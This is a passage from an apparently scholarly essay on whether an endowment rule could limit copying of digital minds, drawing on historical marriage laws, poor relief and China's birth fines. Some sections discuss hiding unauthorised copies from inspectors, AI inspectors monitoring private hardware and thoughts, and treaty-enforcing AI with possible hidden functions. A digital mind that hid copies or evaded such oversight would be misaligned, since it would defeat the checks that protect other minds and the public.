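Voigtländer and Voth trace the custom to the Black Death. So many people died that land became plentiful, and landlords moved from growing grain to keeping sheep and cattle. Ploughing took physical strength, but women could tend animals as well as men could. Landlords hired young women as live-in servants for the whole year and dismissed them if they married or became pregnant. Women who wanted these wages therefore married later and had fewer children, so the population recovered slowly and land stayed plentiful. In Voigtländer and Voth's model, peasant incomes settle at about twice their level before the plague.

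Voigtländer and Voth used English records to test the link between livestock and marriage. Women married later in places whose soil and climate suited grazing, and they estimate that without livestock farming, marriages would have come more than four years earlier. The next link, from late marriage to higher incomes, comes from the Malthusian model rather than from the records. They say that the model isn't meant to match the historical size of the income gain, and that late marriage can't explain all of England's lead by 1700.

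A gain of that size is plausible if population responded to income as weakly as Bouscasse and colleagues found. Even with their higher estimate of this response, a custom that reduced births by 6 per thousand people a year would double the income at which the population is stable, and a third of all births is more than 6 per thousand. The full gain would have taken centuries, however, because the population adjusted so slowly.

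England later moved in the opposite direction. Between 1700 and the 1830s, women's average age at marriage fell from 26 to 23, and population growth rose from zero to 1.75% a year. This fits the slight fall in real wages between 1730 and 1800.

### Poor countries where people married late

If late marriage made countries rich, the countries where people married latest should have done best. Dennison and Ogilvie tested this in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, using 4,705 observations from 39 European countries between 1500 and 1900. The table gives some of their averages, unadjusted for period or type of source.

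| Country | Women's age at first marriage | Women who never married | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 25.2 | 11% | Grew fast and industrialised first |
| Netherlands | 26.5 | 10% | Boomed until about 1670, then stagnated |
| Sweden | 26.6 | 13% | Poor, industrialised late |
| Austria | 26.8 | 28% | Grew slowly |
| Northern Italy | 24.1 | 12% | About as rich as England until 1700 |
| Russia | 20.0 | 9% | Grew slowly under serfdom |

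(Their share of English women who never married is lower than Voigtländer and Voth's. With 11% instead of 17.5%, the custom would have reduced births by 29%, not 34%.)

After adjusting for period and source, Dennison and Ogilvie found that women married significantly later in 11 countries than in England, and all 11 industrialised after England. They also ranked 33 societies by how closely people followed the whole marriage pattern, including living in small households. England tied for eighth place with Bohemia, where landlords still held peasants as serfs, and the Netherlands came fourteenth. The societies that followed the pattern most closely were in Scandinavia and the German-speaking lands, which were poorer and grew more slowly.

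Some economists had argued that England had a special advantage because its people adjusted their marriages and births to the state of the economy. Dennison and Ogilvie cite studies in which marriages responded to the economy at least as strongly in France as in England, and births responded more strongly in Germany than in England.

This is good evidence that late marriage wasn't the main reason some countries grew rich. It is weaker evidence on the narrower claim that matters for an endowment rule, that people with the same land and techniques are better off if there are fewer of them. Swedes might have been poorer still if they had married at 18. Poverty can also cause late marriage, since couples with no savings have to wait, which would make late marriage look less useful than it was. But other differences between countries could easily outweigh whatever late marriage added to incomes.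 Dennison and Ogilvie point to the power of guilds, landlords and village communities, and in parts of Germany those same communities decided who could marry.

### Asking a council for permission

*A Two-Tiered Demographic System* (Guinnane and Ogilvie, 2013) describes how such laws worked in Württemberg, a state in south-west Germany. A couple who wanted to marry had to satisfy their community council that they could support themselves, for instance because one of them would inherit land or become a master in a craft guild. Councils often refused people they regarded as "economically and morally weak", so reputation counted as well as property.

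Local communities had long controlled marriage this way, and after 1800 the state increasingly wrote the controls into law. German legislators worried about overpopulation and growing numbers of poor people, according to John Knodel's *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967). Württemberg began to relax the rules in 1862 and abolished its guilds in 1864. It stopped requiring permission to marry on 1 January 1871, when it joined the new German Empire, but Bavaria kept its stricter version until 1916.

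Historians have disagreed about whether the laws had much effect. Matz, who doubted it, found that the authorities rejected only about 6% of the applications he studied. The marriages they prevented ranged from 0.35% of the number they allowed in the city of Stuttgart to more than 9% in some rural districts. Guinnane and Ogilvie explain that such figures may exaggerate the effect, because some couples reapplied successfully or married somewhere else, but that they also leave out couples who expected a refusal and never applied.

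Guinnane and Ogilvie avoided the problem by comparing the same places before and after repeal. They used registers of births, marriages and deaths from three small communities, Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen. Marriages surged in all three when the law ended, and a short baby boom followed. The number of marriages later fell back to its usual level. This suggests that many couples had been waiting, and that once they had married, the custom of marrying late was enough to hold the number down.

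Many couples whom a council had refused permission to marry lived together and had children anyway. The clearest sign of this is that the proportion of children born outside marriage fell by about half as soon as the law ended, and stayed lower for the rest of the century. In the late 1850s, about 16% of births in Württemberg as a whole were outside marriage, as were 20% to 25% in Bavaria.

Knodel compared German states that had these laws with states with more liberal ones, and concluded that the laws prevented marriages far more effectively than births. Births outside marriage were an accepted part of local life in the Gurk valley in southern Austria. Sumnall (2020), in *The Social and Legal Reception of Illegitimate Births in the Gurk Valley*, finds that Catholic priests there tolerated them between 1868 and 1945, and that people saw some unmarried parents' relationships as a kind of marriage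 without the ceremony.

Württemberg also had massive emigration in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including to America and eastern Europe, partly because of the marriage rules. Men who couldn't marry usually left, while more of the women stayed and remained single. Emigration relieved the pressure on a village's land, but it moved people to other labour markets without reducing their total number.

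### What the insiders did with their power

These controls did not make Württemberg rich. Guinnane and Ogilvie describe its economy as stagnant and think that local control over work and marriage made it poorer than other parts of western Europe. The population doubled from about 320,000 in 1700 to about 640,000 in 1797, although part of that growth was recovery from earlier wars.

The population grew partly because couples had to pass the test only once, not again for each child. Those who could marry had as many children as they could, and married women in their twenties had a baby about every other year. Guinnane and Ogilvie suspect that the total effect on population growth was similar to England's, where more people married but each couple had fewer children.

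The test also didn't secure a good life for the children. In some periods, up to half of the children in these communities died before age five, partly because mothers breastfed so little. Guinnane and Ogilvie suggest that mothers may have been too busy with other work to breastfeed more. The parents had shown that they could support a family, but they didn't have to set anything aside for a particular child. Children whose parents had no permission to marry died even more often.

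The "outsiders" also had trouble earning a living. In Wildberg, about three-quarters of unmarried women and widows spun yarn for the local weavers. According to Dennison and Ogilvie, the guilds and community authorities capped spinners' pay so low that it barely kept them alive. In parts of Germany with rules like these, female servants and labourers earned as little as 40% of what men earned, compared with 60% to 70% in England and the Netherlands. Until 1797, a company of merchants also had the legal right to buy all the weavers' cloth, and it kept out competitors.

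In Württemberg, the people who limited the number of households also limited what outsiders could earn and which trades they could enter, so workers without power gained little of the wage increase that any scarcity of workers should have brought. This makes it hard to isolate the marriage law's own effect on incomes. The law may have raised them slightly, while the other restrictions lowered them by more.

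### Paying labourers to have children

England's Old Poor Law required each parish to tax its residents to support its poor. From the 1790s, many parishes also paid allowances to labourers with large families. Malthus thought this removed any reason to delay marriage, since "the parish is bound to provide for all who are born". He expected the extra children to grow up, compete for work and make labourers poorer. The payments came from a common pool, as would the basic income that copies could exhaust.

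Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, tested this with birth rates from 1826 to 1830 in 214 parishes in south-eastern England. The usual allowance was one shilling and sixpence a week for each eligible child, so each one added about 14% to a farm labourer's yearly earnings of £28. Parishes differed in how many children a family needed to qualify, which greatly affected how much allowance another child would bring. The table assumes that children were born two and a half years apart and that the parish counted only those under ten.

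| Parish starts paying at | Share of south-eastern parishes with allowances, 1832 | Value of the allowance when that child is born | As a share of a year's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third child | 36% | £17.70 | 63% |
| Fourth child | 43% | £9.40 | 34% |
| Fifth child or later | 21% | Nothing | 0% |

(A family whose children are two and a half years apart never has five under the age of ten. In parishes that counted children up to twelve, the fifth child would bring £7.60.)

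If Malthus was right, birth rates should have been highest where parishes started paying at the third child. Researchers before Boyer had mostly compared birth rates in parishes or counties that paid allowances with rates in those that didn't, and the most careful, Huzel, had found lower birth rates where parishes paid. Boyer objected that such comparisons left out everything else that affects births. For example, a parish might have stopped paying because wages had risen, and higher wages would also have led to more marriages and births. Boyer's statistical model controlled for income, housing and other local conditions, and he concluded that the allowances did raise birth rates.

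He also found that birth rates depended on how much housing was available, which Malthus would also have expected. In 1807 Malthus opposed a bill that would have let parishes build cottages for the poor, because he thought the difficulty of finding a home kept people from marrying early.

Boyer's result improves on simple comparisons, but cause could still run the other way, since a parish with many large families had more reason to pay allowances. More recently, Wrigley and Smith (2019) disagreed with him in *Malthus and the Poor Law*. They used the 1851 census, which recorded age, sex and marital status together. They compared marriage patterns in counties that had many farm labourers and had widely adopted the allowances with patterns in other counties, and concluded that Malthus was mistaken.

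The two studies measure different things. The census was taken 17 years after Parliament reformed the Poor Law, and it shows who was married, not how many children they had. County figures can also hide differences between parishes, which set their own rules. But Malthus's argument was mainly about early marriage, so the census does test his claim. In *Welfare reform, 1834*, Clark and Page used differences between parishes before the reform to look for the harms that Malthus and other economists had blamed on poor relief, and found no evidence of them. Gregory Clark's own Malthusian model, however, implies that poor relief lowers living standards in the long run.

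So it is uncertain whether the allowances raised births. If they did, the effect was hard to find, even where a third child brought in more than half a year's earnings. Parents still had to raise the child and meet most of its costs for years. A creator of digital minds who could draw on a common pool would not have that burden, so the weak response in England gives little reason to expect a weak response from such creators.

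### Why a delay protects humans better than copies

Late marriage could raise human incomes permanently because people die, and if people have fewer children at each income level, incomes must be higher for births to match deaths. Digital minds don't have to age or die. Under free entry, making a third fewer copies at every wage above running cost changes only how long the wage takes to fall to that cost. In the earlier illustration, the half-life of a wage gain would rise from about six weeks to about nine.

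Making minds wait before they copy themselves would have a similarly limited effect. A woman who married four years later lost four fertile years, but a digital mind could still make all the copies it wanted after a four-year wait.

An endowment rule adds a cost to every new mind and so raises the wage at which copying stops. The marriage laws required a couple to prove their means only once, and did not require them to give each child property of its own. If a government likewise made creators prove only once that they were rich, they could then make as many copies as they liked, and competition would still push the wage down to running cost. The failure of the marriage laws to make Württemberg prosperous is therefore weak evidence against endowments.

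An endowment rule would exclude the poor, as the marriage laws did. A mind that lives on the guaranteed income of 4 and saves 2 a year at 5% interest would need more than 22 years to save 80 for a single copy, while a rich owner of resources could pay at once. How much this matters depends on how much digital minds care about having copies. People in Württemberg who couldn't marry were shut out of much of adult life, but a mind that couldn't afford a copy might not miss having one. The poor mind would also gain from the rule, because it would compete with far fewer copies for work. Württemberg's spinners got no such benefit while the guilds held down their pay.

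A fixed sum of money would leave officials less room for abuse than a judgement about whether someone is morally fit to marry. But whoever chose the sum would have interests of their own. Copying makes workers without property poorer and resource owners richer, so the workers would want an endowment high enough to stop all copying, and the owners would want one close to zero. Minds that don't exist yet would have no say. After they were created, existing workers could still try to keep them out of the better jobs, as the guilds did, but the endowment would at least give them an income that didn't depend on getting those jobs.

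Another flaw in the German laws was that councils could stop a couple from marrying but not from having children. An endowment rule would have to apply whenever anyone starts a new mind, whether or not the creator asks for permission. If creators hid copies to evade the rule, those copies would have no endowment and would probably be the worst off, as the children of unmarried outsiders were.

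## Could an endowment rule be enforced?

If the law requires an endowment of 80 and the interest rate is 5%, a creator who avoids providing it saves 4 a year on each copy. A creator could avoid it by lending the endowment instead of giving it, though a law could stop this by counting debts against the endowment. Creators could also make their copies in another country, hide them, or claim that they aren't minds.

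### Competition between countries

Hanson told io9 that a more competitive economy would select more strongly against places whose regulations put them at a disadvantage. If most governments were cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few places that weren't, and those places would soon dominate the world. If that economy doubled every month, as Hanson estimates, a country that hesitated for a year would fall behind by a factor of about 4,000.

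In the numerical example, an endowment rule could cut a country's output by 80%. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources. The first requires an endowment of 80 and the second requires nothing. If employers can hire only local minds, copying stops at a wage of 5 in the first country, with 2 million minds, and at a wage of 1 in the second, with 50 million. The first country then produces 20 million a year and the second produces 100 million.

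The first country's workers still earn five times as much, so the rule has worked for them. The difference in power is also smaller than the difference in output, because the second country spends half its output on keeping its minds running. That leaves it 50 million a year for everything else, including weapons, while the first country has 18 million. This gap could still matter. Bostrom and Shulman worry about a race for unclaimed resources, especially in space, because a society that won it could grow far larger than the others and then coerce them easily.

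The higher wage won't last if employers can hire foreign minds over a network. Hanson expects most emulations to do desk jobs in virtual offices, so they could work for an employer anywhere. Employers in the first country would hire foreign minds at a wage of 1, and the local wage would fall to 1.

A border charge could prevent this. If employers had to pay the government 4 a year for each foreign mind without an endowment, a foreign worker would cost them 5, the same as a local one. In the earlier notation, the charge has to equal rK/s, the amount by which the rule raises the local wage. The country could exempt foreign minds that have endowments. Foreign creators who wanted to sell work there would then have to either face the charge or follow the rule.

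The same charge would have to apply to goods. A product that takes a foreign mind half a year to make would need a charge of 2, and customs officials would have to find out how much work went into it. Exporters would also need a refund, or they would lose their foreign customers to producers who pay a fifth of the wage.

Owners can also move resources abroad. In this example, a given amount of energy or material earns its owner five times as much in the second country, because so many more minds there compete to use it. If half of the first country's resources went abroad, the wage of its 2 million minds would drop from 5 to about 3.5. To prevent this, the government would have to tax or restrict exports of any resource that, unlike land, can be moved.

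A country could instead refuse to recognise unendowed copies, so that nobody could legally hire them. If employers obeyed, this would protect wages as much as a very high border charge. But an employer who hired a copy illegally could treat it as badly as they liked, because a copy without legal recognition can't complain to anyone, and a charge on the employer avoids that problem.

### Hidden copies and the inspection of computers

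Higher wages make hidden copies more tempting, and Hanson told io9 that preventing them might take draconian enforcement.

Fines alone would not be enough. Suppose a creator owns 200, the average holding at the start of the numerical example, and loses all of it if the authorities find any hidden copies. One hidden copy earns 4 a year, so hiding it loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 2% a year. Ten copies earn 40 a year, but the creator still risks only 200, so the chance of discovery must be above 20% to deter hiding them. With more than fifty copies, hiding them pays even if the authorities are certain to find them within the year, unless the authorities also seize what the copies have earned.

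Large numbers of minds are harder to hide, however, because they use a lot of electricity. On the rough figures given earlier, a 1,000-watt chip could run four or five minds. Lowering the wage from 5 to 4 would take 2.25 million extra minds, which would need about 500,000 chips and 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. Inspectors would probably notice one building using that much power, unless it was a data centre that already used far more, but they would be much less likely to notice one chip in each of half a million homes.

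A few hidden minds would barely affect wages, but their owner could still enslave or torture them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a mind, including privately owned computers. They want something like child protection services.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a way to limit the loss of privacy. The inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then forget everything else. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. But they accept that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

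An inspector that forgets what it saw prevents leaks, but a government could use it to search for banned political writing just as easily as for unendowed minds. The search would be more intrusive for digital minds than for humans, because it would cover the hardware they think with. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulators may need to monitor private thoughts, since a sufficiently capable AI could create other minds inside its own and abuse them.

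Many emulations might want inspections anyway, to protect themselves from being stolen. Hanson warned in 1994 that the theft of a single copy could lead to millions of enslaved copies. But he also thought people might use cryptography to hide copying even from a world government.

### Calling a worker a tool

A creator who can't hide a worker could claim that it is only software. That claim would be hard to disprove while people disagree about machine consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman warn against judging by appearances. An AI system that works on spreadsheets might share the relevant features of a sentient animal without having a face or a body. Companies that wanted to avoid paying endowments would have a reason to make their workers look like tools.

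An emulation is the clearest case, because it could argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could. But its owner might not let it talk to anyone, or might admit that it is a mind and still claim it as property, in which case any endowment would belong to the owner. Hanson advised against treating uploads as property because slaves and other segregated groups have often rebelled.

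Claiming that workers aren't minds, and so are exempt from an endowment rule, would lower wages even if the claim were true. If unconscious software can do a job for 1 a year, nobody will pay a mind 5 to do it. An endowment rule that covers only minds can therefore keep wages up only in work that unconscious software can't do as cheaply.

Lawmakers could respond by charging 80 for every machine worker. The money would go to the worker if it was a mind and to the public if it wasn't, so creators would gain nothing by denying that it was one. But this would also tax useful automation, and officials would have to decide how much software counts as one worker. A company might register a hundred copies as one mind running at a hundred times normal speed, and pay 80 instead of 8,000.

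### China's fees for unauthorised births

Between 1979 and 2021, China charged parents for having children without permission. The money went to the government, not the child, so the fee was closer to the tax on copies that Hanson suggested in 1994 than to an endowment. The fee is still useful evidence of how people respond when a new person costs them a large sum.

The State Council's *Measures for Administration of Collection of Social Maintenance Fees* (2002) based the fee on local average income and adjusted it for the parents' income and the circumstances of the birth. Provinces set the rates and county officials decided individual cases. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Treatment of "illegal" or "black" children born outside the family planning policy* (2016) cites reports that the fee could reach ten times a person's yearly income and that a 2014 change capped it at three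 times the local average. Caixin Global's *County stirs controversy with plan to fine multichild families* (2018), though, still gives a maximum of ten times a couple's yearly income, but adds that officials had rarely imposed such fines in recent years.

Researchers can estimate the effect of the fines because provinces raised them at different times. Liaoning raised its fine from one year's income to five in 1992, and Guizhou from two years' income to five in 1998. In *The "Missing Girls" of China and the Unintended Consequences*, Ebenstein (2008) found that doubling the fine made mothers aged 35 to 40 who had only daughters 10.2 percentage points less likely to have a second child, and less likely to have a third by the same amount.

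Some of that effect probably came from other punishments, such as losing a government job. Ebenstein could not measure these and treats them as essentially random. However, Huang, Lei and Zhao (2014) say in *One-Child Policy and the Rise of Man-Made Twins* that higher fines usually came with stricter policies of other kinds.

Huang (2019) also used differences between provinces and found that people who grew up under stricter limits had fewer children and higher household incomes. They also got more education and were more likely to have white-collar jobs, which could explain the higher incomes. The result therefore doesn't show that fewer births raised wages by making workers scarce.

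Parents also found ways around the rules. Where fines were higher, a child born after one or more daughters was more likely to be a boy, because some parents who could afford only one more child aborted girls. Reported twin births rose from 3.5 per thousand in the late 1960s to 7.5 in the early 2000s. Huang and colleagues attribute at least a third of the increase to the policy, partly because parents registered two children of different ages as twins. In one group of villages in Yunnan, officials found that 18 of the 23 pairs of twins reported as born in 1999 were fake. Someone could try to evade an endowment rule in a similar way, by registering a hundred copies as one fast mind.

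Other children never appeared in the register. The 2010 census counted about 13 million unregistered people, or 1% of the population. According to China Daily (2015), over 60% of them were children whose parents couldn't register them without paying a large sum. But the Canadian board notes that a newspaper with a similar figure gave no source for it. Xinhua's *China working to register 'black' citizens* (2016) reports that some officials may have refused to register these children and some parents may have kept quiet for fear of punishment. The children couldn't go to public schools or claim back the cost of health care.

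The fines also had less effect on parents who couldn't pay. *Family planning and fertility inequality* finds that although officials based the fines on income, poor people were freer to have extra children because the government could take only what they had. This partly explains why birth rates were lower in rich cities. A creator who owned 200 and had a thousand hidden copies would benefit from the same limit.

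China's experience suggests that charging parents for extra children can reduce births, at least where the government has officials in every village. Enforcing such a charge on copies would be harder. Neighbours notice a pregnancy, and a child eventually needs a school and a doctor, but a copy needs only a chip. Creators would also have more reason to evade the charge, because a hidden copy would earn them money from the first day, whereas an unauthorised child cost its parents money for years.

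### How much of the world must a rule cover?

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban on uploading would only delay it. He thought delay would do harm because hardware would keep getting cheaper, which would make the change more sudden and give the first few uploads an even bigger advantage over later ones. He has since written that in the very long run, only strong regulation by a government spanning the universe could keep living standards from falling to near subsistence.

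Bostrom also thinks piecemeal regulation would fail, but he sees this as a reason to seek wider coordination. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he argues that people could control the direction of evolution only under a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level. A world government is one possible form of singleton.

A treaty might also enforce the rule if countries couldn't break it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement permanently. Rival countries could build one together, or the less advanced country could design it and the more advanced one inspect it, which would make hidden functions less likely. Neither method works if the less advanced country lacks the skill to do its part. Bostrom and Shulman also think AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, and a country that profits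 from cheap copies has little reason to sign.

A rule that covers only part of the world can still help. The table assumes that countries with the rule require an endowment of 80 and that their border charges work.

| Share of resources under the rule | Minds earning 5 | Minds earning 1 | Share of all minds earning 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 million | 100% |
| 50% | 2 million | 50 million | 96% |
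| 90% | 3.6 million | 10 million | 74% |
| 99% | 4 million | 1 million | 20% |
| 100% | 4 million | 0 | 0% |

If the rule covers half of the world's resources, it halves the number of minds on subsistence wages. Those minds are still 96% of the total, because the places without a rule fill up with copies. The typical mind earns more than its running cost only if the rule covers more than about 96% of the world's resources. Hanson's pessimism is therefore justified if the aim is to protect the typical mind, but a single country can protect its own workers as long as it can control its borders and defend itself.

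If the border charges failed completely, the wage would fall to 1 everywhere. Minds that already had an endowment would keep their 4 a year in interest, but nobody could profit from creating more endowed minds.

### Copies that exist illegally

Once an unendowed copy is running, the government could enforce the limit on numbers by deleting it, but that would kill someone for what their creator did.

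A copy made by a thief shares none of the blame, but an emulation that copied itself without permission is a harder case, because the copy remembers deciding to do it. Hanson asked which copies to punish for the crimes of one. He suggested that the law could hold all of them responsible, preferably through fines, which families of copies could insure against. Bostrom and Shulman also think related copies may share responsibilities. That might justify making the copy pay part of a fine, but it would hardly justify deleting it.

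China eventually separated the child's rights from the parents' debt. In January 2016 the government banned all preconditions for registration, according to the National Health Commission's *State Council urges registration of ‘hukou-less’ citizens* (2016). In Guangdong, parents still owed the fine and could end up in court, but the child could register first. About 746,000 people registered across China in the first five months of that year.

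A law on digital minds could do the same, and also cancel any claim the creator has on the copy's wages. At a wage of 5 and a running cost of 1, a copy that saved everything it could would have an endowment of 80 after about 14 years. The creator would get nothing, so illegal copying would be profitable only while the copy stayed hidden. The copy would also have a good reason to report its creator, if it could reach anyone outside. Creators would probably respond by choosing loyal minds to copy or by cutting the copies off from the network.

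This would not deter people who want copies for their own sake, because legal recognition gives them what they wanted. The government could take their wealth to fund the endowments, but a creator who owned 200 and made a thousand copies would leave 79,800 unpaid. If the public paid the rest, people with nothing to lose could make as many copies as they liked.

Storage is a cheaper option. If a copy can't find work and agrees to be paused, the government could store it and invest whatever money is recovered from the creator. At 5% interest, 10 would grow to 80 in about 43 years. The copy would not experience the wait, but everyone it knew would have moved on by the time it resumed.

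Some creators might also make copies to gain their votes. Bostrom and Shulman think a government could discourage this by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if the copies have the same moral status as everyone else. A copy would probably miss a vote less than its property or running time, but it would still have fewer rights than others because of something its creator did.

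## Is a large population on subsistence incomes a bad outcome?

Enforcing an endowment rule through border charges, inspections of private computers and seizures of property imposes heavy burdens, which a government should impose only if the rule prevents something bad. In the numerical example, requiring no endowment leads to 100 million minds with an income of 1 each, and requiring an endowment of 80 leads to 4 million minds with an income of 5 each. Which outcome is better depends on how good life is on an income of 1, and on whether extra lives make the world better.

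### Life on bare running cost

A human who can barely afford to survive is often hungry, cold and ill. A digital mind needs no food and catches no human diseases, so a low income need not hurt it in these ways. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or sudden unexpected death. He also thinks poverty would carry less shame where most people are poor. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he adds that the emulations' surroundings would look luxurious to us.

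A mind on a subsistence income spends all of it on hardware and has no reserve. If its wage falls by a tenth, it can't pay for the hardware it needs. Running more slowly doesn't help, because at half speed it needs about half the hardware but also earns about half as much. Unless someone pays to store it, it faces deletion. It also can't afford leisure, since resting uses hardware too.

Hanson suggests that emulations could retire comfortably and indefinitely once they were no longer competitive. Running a mind at a hundredth of normal speed would cost about 1% as much, so at 5% interest, a fund worth 20% of a year's normal running cost would cover it indefinitely. A mind whose wage was just 1% above its normal running cost could save that much in about 14 years, but a mind that earned exactly its running cost never could. A very small margin above subsistence could therefore make these lives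 much more secure.

The answer also depends largely on whether emulations would enjoy their work. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks it isn't obvious that they would be happy working all the time. Creators would probably choose people who like work, but they would have no reason to preserve happiness that didn't make anyone work harder. A commenter there similarly argues that the luxurious surroundings Hanson describes would last only if they didn't distract emulations from their work.

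### Hanson's defence of a Malthusian world

Hanson thinks such a world could be good, and he argues partly from history. Almost every animal that ever lived had the equivalent of a subsistence wage, as did almost every human until a few centuries ago, and a billion people still do. Caplan objects that this would not comfort any middle-class parent whose child was going to earn so little. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that calling a fact "worth remembering" is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan responds at Econlib (2016) by accusing Hanson of presenting the emulation economy favourably and then, when challenged, saying that he is only describing it.

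Caplan is right that a condition can be both common and bad. The historical comparison is also loose, because human subsistence often left people, such as Clark's English labourer of 1400, with a margin that digital minds would lack. Surveys don't establish how people with few possessions feel about their lives either. *Hunter-gatherer happiness* discusses a survey in which hunter-gatherers reported happiness of 5.83 on a 7-point scale, a figure so high that it may reflect how they understood the questions.

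Hanson's second argument is that people who copy themselves choose this outcome. Copying may leave each copy with less wealth, but someone who makes a thousand poor copies apparently prefers them to a single rich one. Hanson compares this choice to that of parents who prefer the expense of children to a rich life of leisure.

More recently, Hanson has argued that Malthusian competition would correct a fault in human culture. He thinks the world's dominant culture is drifting into dysfunction because it has too little variety and faces too little selection. He expects world population to start falling within a few decades, which would lead to a long pause in innovation. Within a few centuries, fast-growing groups such as the Amish and Haredim would displace today's culture. He thinks that if digital minds arrived before the pause, competition among them would select for cultures that last,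 and that people should be eager for this.

However, selection favours cultures that survive and spread, and these may not be good for their members. The argument also supports competition more than it supports poverty. Under an endowment rule, families that invest well could still afford more copies than those that invest badly, so selection would continue at an income of 5. It would be slower, but unsuccessful families would stop multiplying instead of losing their hardware.

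Hanson asks people who dislike this future to study it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. Foragers criticised the way farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial life. He compares hasty critics to parents who disown a child over an opinion that may matter less to them than they think. But he accepts that some people might study the lives of emulations in detail and still reject them.

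### Workers who can't afford to quit

Caplan (2016) expects emulations to have much worse lives than Hanson describes. He thinks a large majority would in effect be slaves, because most humans would feel little sympathy for them and would control which brains to copy. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies of one mind with death to find out how much it can do, then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain unless they did as much.

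Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for routine, physical labour, and that the most productive people today have different motives. Caplan answers that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. He says Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. He thinks past slave owners also offered rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners of copies would have much better information about what each copy could do.

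The Soviet bomb is only one example. Good information about ability also doesn't remove the need for supervision. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, points out that a human who checked on fast emulations once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years. Shipowners had similar trouble supervising sailors on the longest voyages.

Owners might not need threats if they copy docile people. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says the most productive people he knows are not remotely "robot-like", and asks Caplan to name any workers who fit the description. Neither has evidence about copied minds, but Hanson's challenge is fair, since Caplan's forecast depends on finding people who are both exceptionally capable and exceptionally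 submissive.

Caplan also assumes that humans can own emulations. A law that let minds hold property and leave their jobs would rule out the slavery he describes, but his point about quitting would still apply to a free mind with an income of 1. If it quits, it must find another job immediately or lose its hardware. Competition between employers gives it some protection, and a permanent fund would give it more.

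Caplan wouldn't regret the outcome he predicts, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right about that, humans become very rich and nobody suffers.

### Copies that would agree to anything

Hanson's second argument relies on people's willingness to make copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough to protect digital minds, and they also warn that someone could engineer that consent. Hanson described in 1994 how an experimenter might do this by altering a mind with the equivalent of drugs or torture, seeing whether it became more willing to work, and then starting again from the same saved state. He doesn't advocate this, and he expects ordinary human variety to supply enough willing workers.

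Consent can mislead even if nobody alters a mind, because the original decides before the copy exists. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggests that some egoists would consent with almost no assurances because they wouldn't identify with their copies. The commenter adds that minds facing starvation might let others experiment on them in return for a promise that they won't end up in abject pain.

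Selection also means that people's approval of their own existence can't by itself show that their lives are good. Suppose one person in a thousand would be glad to exist under any conditions, and only such people agree to be copied at an income of 1. In a survey of the resulting population, nearly everyone would say they were glad to exist, however miserable they were. The answers would be the same if lenders had instead chosen people who truly enjoy hard work, although those people would have good lives.

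Bostrom and Shulman want creators to avoid making miserable minds and to make minds that are likely to approve of having been created. They also suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could review the effects of a change and veto it. This would protect the mind from changes it would once have rejected, but not if the saved version was willing to accept anything.

### What competition might strip away

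Even if the first emulations had good lives, their successors might not. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that once minds could edit themselves and each other, Malthusian competition would remove everything unprofitable. Love, family, art and hobbies would disappear, because minds that spent resources on them would lose out to minds that didn't.

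Small differences would be enough. Suppose two families start out the same size, and one grows 2% less each month because it spends time on music. After about 29 years, the other family is a thousand times as large.

Alexander quotes a more extreme possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that consciousness might give no competitive advantage. Economic growth could then produce an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it, "a Disneyland with no children". In 2004, Bostrom had already explored scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but the outcome is still dystopian.

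Alexander's conclusion depends heavily on people being able to edit minds. People could copy a brain without understanding it, and Hanson told a reader at Econlib that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part they could cut out while leaving the rest working. If a mind needs friends and rest to do its job well, competition will preserve them. Hanson reports in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander accepts nearly all of his book's claims about the effects of cheap emulations. Competition is more likely to strip away the traits Alexander fears losing at a later stage, when people can redesign minds.

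An endowment would slow this process but not stop it. A mind with a guaranteed income of 4 could spend it on music and keep running. Minds that saved the money instead could afford more copies of themselves, so music lovers would become a smaller share of the population without dying out.

### Comparing 100 million minds with 4 million

Let b be the yearly welfare of a mind with an income of 1, and g the extra welfare that an income of 5 brings. Zero is the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worse than nothing. The total view in population ethics ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it favours the larger population when

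100b > 4(b + g)

or when b is more than a twenty-fourth of g. The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per mind. A critical-level view adds up welfare too, but first subtracts a fixed amount for each mind, so that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level.

The table applies these views to two invented cases. In both, a mind with an income of 5 has a welfare of 10. The larger population's score comes first.

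| View | Welfare of 2 at an income of 1 | Welfare of 0.2 at an income of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 million against 40 million: larger wins | 20 million against 40 million: smaller wins |
| Average | 2 against 10: smaller wins | 0.2 against 10: smaller wins |
| Critical level of 1 | 100 million against 36 million: larger wins | −80 million against 36 million: smaller wins |
| Critical level of 2 | 0 against 32 million: smaller wins | −180 million against 32 million: smaller wins |

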